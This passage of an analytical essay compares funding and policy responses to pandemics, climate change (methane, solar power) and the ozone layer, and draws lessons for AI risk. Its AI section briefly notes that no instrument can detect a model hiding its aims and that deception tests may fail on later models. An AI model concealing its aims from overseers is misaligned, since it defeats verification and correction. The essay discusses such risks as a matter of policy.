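Before the pandemic, the best-known new effort was CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. It began in 2017 with $460m from governments and foundations. During the pandemic, governments and their advisers proposed far larger sums:

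| Plan | Amount sought | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US preparedness plan, 2021 | $65.3bn over 7 to 10 years | Congress did not fund the plan as proposed |
| US budget request, 2022 | $88.2bn over 5 years | Congress did not provide it |
| CEPI's plan for 2022–2026 | $3.5bn | About $1.5bn pledged at its 2022 summit |
| Extra international funding for preparedness | $10.5bn a year | $885m in the Pandemic Fund's first two rounds of grants |

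The 2022 request was less than 2% of the roughly $4.6tn the US government provided for its Covid-19 response. One would expect this difference given Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness.

The warning did lead to some lasting funding. The annual budget of BARDA, the US agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, rose by about 70%, from $562m in 2020 to $950m in 2023. That is a substantial increase for one agency, but tiny compared with the plans. Part of the work was also easy to reverse. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500m.

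The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022 to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. Its first two rounds of grants averaged about $440m a year, or 4% of the estimated funding gap. The fund reports that these grants attracted another $6bn from other sources. If all of that money were new, the fund would be much more effective than its budget alone suggests, but countries might have spent some of it on their health systems anyway.

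Preparedness budgets also leave out much of what the world gained during the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies developed effective vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, and their methods could speed up the next vaccine. There is now little left to do to show that mRNA vaccines can work, but there is still work to do on factories that can make them quickly for poor countries.

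#### Where preparedness stands in 2026

Governments are still promising to prepare for pandemics. The UN General Assembly adopted a new declaration on pandemic preparedness with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). In a July draft, leaders expressed concern that the world was "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*). At the meeting, they stressed the need for sustained investment (WHO, 2026, *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics*).

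WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but left out the details of how countries would share samples of dangerous microbes and the vaccines made using them. Countries can't begin joining the agreement until they agree on those details. They were still negotiating in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

Money is harder to obtain than votes. *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) reports several significant pledges to global health but describes the sector as struggling. Britain promised up to £100m for CEPI's next strategy, compared with £160m in 2022. At a summit in October, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a national security asset instead of optional health spending (Sassmannshausen,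 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The companies would benefit from any resulting contracts. Still, the turn to a new argument suggests that the memory of Covid-19 is not enough to secure the money.

#### A treaty with a tiny office

Preventing deliberate pandemics remained a very small field. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of germ weapons, but the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that its annual budget was only $1.4m, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. When governments reviewed the treaty in 2022, they agreed to add one staff member to its support office.

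CEPI's 2022 pledges were about a thousand times the treaty office's budget, but that doesn't make a dollar for the office a thousand times as valuable. Extra staff could help countries write laws and report on their laboratories. Even with ten times the money, though, the office couldn't check a suspected weapons programme, because the treaty has no inspectors and its members would have to agree by consensus to create a system of inspections.

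Free software for screening DNA orders already exists, so the price of software can't be why a company doesn't screen. A person who gets one large country to require screening and check that companies comply would probably help more than another programmer would.

Covid-19 is strong evidence that a vivid warning can produce an enormous response without leading to lasting work on every important part of the problem. It is weaker evidence about preventing deliberate attacks, because most people didn't think of Covid-19 as a weapon and so were concerned about a different danger.

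### Climate change

Climate change has attracted far more money for far longer. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted $1.9tn of climate finance worldwide in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, philanthropists gave about $6bn to $10bn a year as of 2024, equal to at most roughly 0.5% of that total.

Most of the $1.9tn is investment in assets such as solar farms, railways and electric cars, often by people who expect a profit. Like AI companies' spending on monitoring, this investment makes the field look more crowded than it is for a donor who funds policy work.

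The money is also spread unevenly. According to the Climate Policy Initiative, energy received 44% of the money for reducing emissions in 2021 and 2022, and transport received 29%. Agriculture and industry received less than 4%, though farming and other land use cause about 22% of greenhouse gas emissions and industry about 24%. Adaptation to a hotter climate received about $63bn a year, roughly 5% of all climate finance.

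#### Methane

Methane has caused about 30% of the warming since the Industrial Revolution. It breaks down in about 12 years, so reducing emissions slows warming quickly. Yet the Climate Policy Initiative found in 2022 that efforts to cut methane received $11.6bn a year, less than 2% of climate finance. It estimated that these efforts needed about ten times as much.

More money did arrive, though far less than that. In 2021, over 100 countries promised to reduce the world's methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030, and philanthropists committed $328m to help. Spending in 2021 and 2022 was $13.7bn a year, up 18% from the previous count, but some of that increase would have come without the pledge.

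Early support was most successful at detecting methane leaks. Donors helped to pay for MethaneSAT, an $88m satellite that found leaks from oil and gas fields until it lost contact with Earth in June 2025, 15 months after its launch. The UN Environment Programme now sends satellite alerts to governments and companies, which responded to 12% of them in its 2025 count, up from 1% a year earlier. Detecting a leak doesn't stop it, so a person who can get a ministry to respond to the other 88% may now be more valuable than another satellite.

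Emissions have responded much less than funding. The UN programme estimated in 2025 that if countries carried out all their plans, methane emissions would fall by 8% by 2030, far short of the promised 30%. The International Energy Agency calculates that companies could avoid about 30% of methane emissions from fossil fuels at no net cost, because they could sell the gas they save. If that is right, a cheap, known and important improvement remains undone after decades of concern about climate change. However, small companies may lack the pipes to collect the gas, and managers may have more profitable uses for their time.

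Methane is therefore a better example than rainforests of a neglected solution to a crowded problem. It also shows why a donor should keep checking which work is still neglected. Mapping leaks was an excellent use of early money, but governments now receive thousands of maps that they don't act on.

#### Solar power

Solar panels are a well-known case of early effort making later effort cheaper. Panel costs fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik's *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018) attributes roughly 60% of this decline to policies that expanded the market, such as subsidies for buyers. Research mattered most in the early years, and larger factories became more important after 2001.

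Germany was an early large buyer of solar panels. A law passed in 2000, under a government that included the Green Party, guaranteed people a high price for solar electricity for 20 years. Public concern about the environment helped bring that government to power, but a few members of parliament also had to write a workable law.

The law was a very expensive way to cut German emissions. The economist Manuel Frondel and colleagues estimated in 2010 that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide with solar power cost €716, 53 times the market price of a European emissions permit. Their estimate left out the effect of German subsidies on solar panel prices elsewhere.

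Todd Gerarden's *Demanding Innovation* (2023) examines that effect using a model of competition among panel manufacturers. It estimates that subsidies raised worldwide solar adoption by 49% between 2010 and 2015, and that counting the innovation they encouraged increases their environmental benefits by at least 22%. These estimates depend on how well the model predicts what manufacturers would have done without subsidies. They support the view that one country's spending made panels cheaper for others, though by less than the 97% fall alone might suggest.

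The value of further spending on solar panels depends on whether the aim is to lower their price or to buy more of them. Panel prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total number produced has doubled. In 2000, the world had little more than one gigawatt of solar capacity and panels cost roughly $5 a watt, so doubling that capacity would have cost about $5bn. By 2024, the world had passed 2,000 gigawatts, and another doubling would cost $200bn even at $0.10 a watt. Another 20% price cut therefore cost about 40 times as much as in 2000, while each dollar bought 50 times as many panels.

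Funding to make solar power cheap was most valuable early, when few people cared, and its returns have since diminished sharply. Returns have increased for those who simply want more clean electricity, because the same money now buys much more of it.

Governments and companies paid for nearly all of this, so solar power is poor evidence of what philanthropists can achieve. 80,000 Hours cites it as a model for meat substitutes, which also cost more than the product they are meant to replace. But many subsidised technologies never became cheap. Nuclear power stations in the United States and France, for example, became more expensive as companies built more of them.

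### What carries over to AI risks

AI most resembles the ozone case in how few actors are involved. A few companies develop the most capable AI systems, and few factories can make the chips they need. Governments could restrict chip sales to countries that reject an agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. But a finished AI model is software, so once someone publishes or steals it, anyone with enough computers can run a copy, whereas more CFCs have to be manufactured.

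AI companies have much more to lose from stopping than DuPont did. DuPont could replace a minor product with a more expensive one, but Anthropic's value rests on selling ever more capable AI, for which there is no safe substitute. If researchers found a cheap way to make powerful systems reliably controllable, companies could have a motive like DuPont's. Public pressure would then be more effective, because politicians could demand a safeguard that companies could provide.

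Measurement is also harder for AI. A station in South Korea can detect a banned gas from a factory in China without China's permission, but no instrument can detect from abroad that a model is hiding its aims. An effective treaty could therefore depend on work on ways to verify what developers are doing, which is also a subproblem in its own right.

AI moves much faster than any of these three risks. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the CFC hypothesis. Four years after the hypothesis, the United States had banned most CFC spray cans, but there was no international treaty. AI reached the same four-year mark in November 2026, counting from the release of ChatGPT. On the same timetable, an AI treaty would arrive in 2035, and several generations of AI systems would have been replaced by then.

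Shah expected people to learn from small AI failures before a catastrophic one. Pandemics are a discouraging precedent, because most countries still lacked enough masks and tests in 2020 despite serious warnings from SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014. In the case of the ozone layer, however, governments limited CFCs before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic hole. Small failures are evidently not sufficient for a good response, and not always necessary. They may be more useful in AI, because an engineer can often reproduce a software fault in a laboratory within hours. But that requires the company that has the fault to report it.

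Solar power may also have a partial equivalent in work on AI risk. The first careful inspection of an AI company will be slow and expensive, but inspectors could do later ones faster by reusing its contracts, software and lessons. Early funding would then make all later inspections cheaper. The comparison is weaker for tests of the models themselves, because a method for finding deception in one generation of AI may fail on the next, whereas solar panels still work much as they did in 1976.

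### Cases chosen with hindsight

People tell the story of the ozone layer so often because it ended well. WMO says the Montreal Protocol is "widely regarded as the most successful ever environmental treaty", so it is far from typical. People can choose a case that fits what they already believe about whether public concern solves problems, such as ozone if they think it does or pandemics if they doubt it.

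The explanations have the same weakness. In the early 1980s, the industry argued that replacing CFCs would be slow and very expensive, although cheap substitutes and the small number of producers look decisive now. Hand-picked histories, like the three AI cases, can suggest an explanation but not prove it. The rule about slow-moving disasters also came from a hand-picked list.

A fairer method starts from a list written before the outcomes were known. In 1989, Gallup began asking Americans how much they worried about environmental problems, including damage to the ozone layer, acid rain, global warming and the loss of tropical rainforests. Countries have nearly eliminated CFCs, and US power stations have cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, by more than 90% since 1990. But global greenhouse gas emissions have risen, and the tropics lost a record 6.7 million hectares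 of old-growth forest in 2024.

Four cases, two of which drew strong responses, are too few to give a reliable success rate, and Gallup asked only about problems that were already famous. A comparison also needs problems that worried few people at the time, since some of those improved too. For AI, repeated counts of the MIT map's 24 categories would cover both risks that worry many people and risks that worry few.
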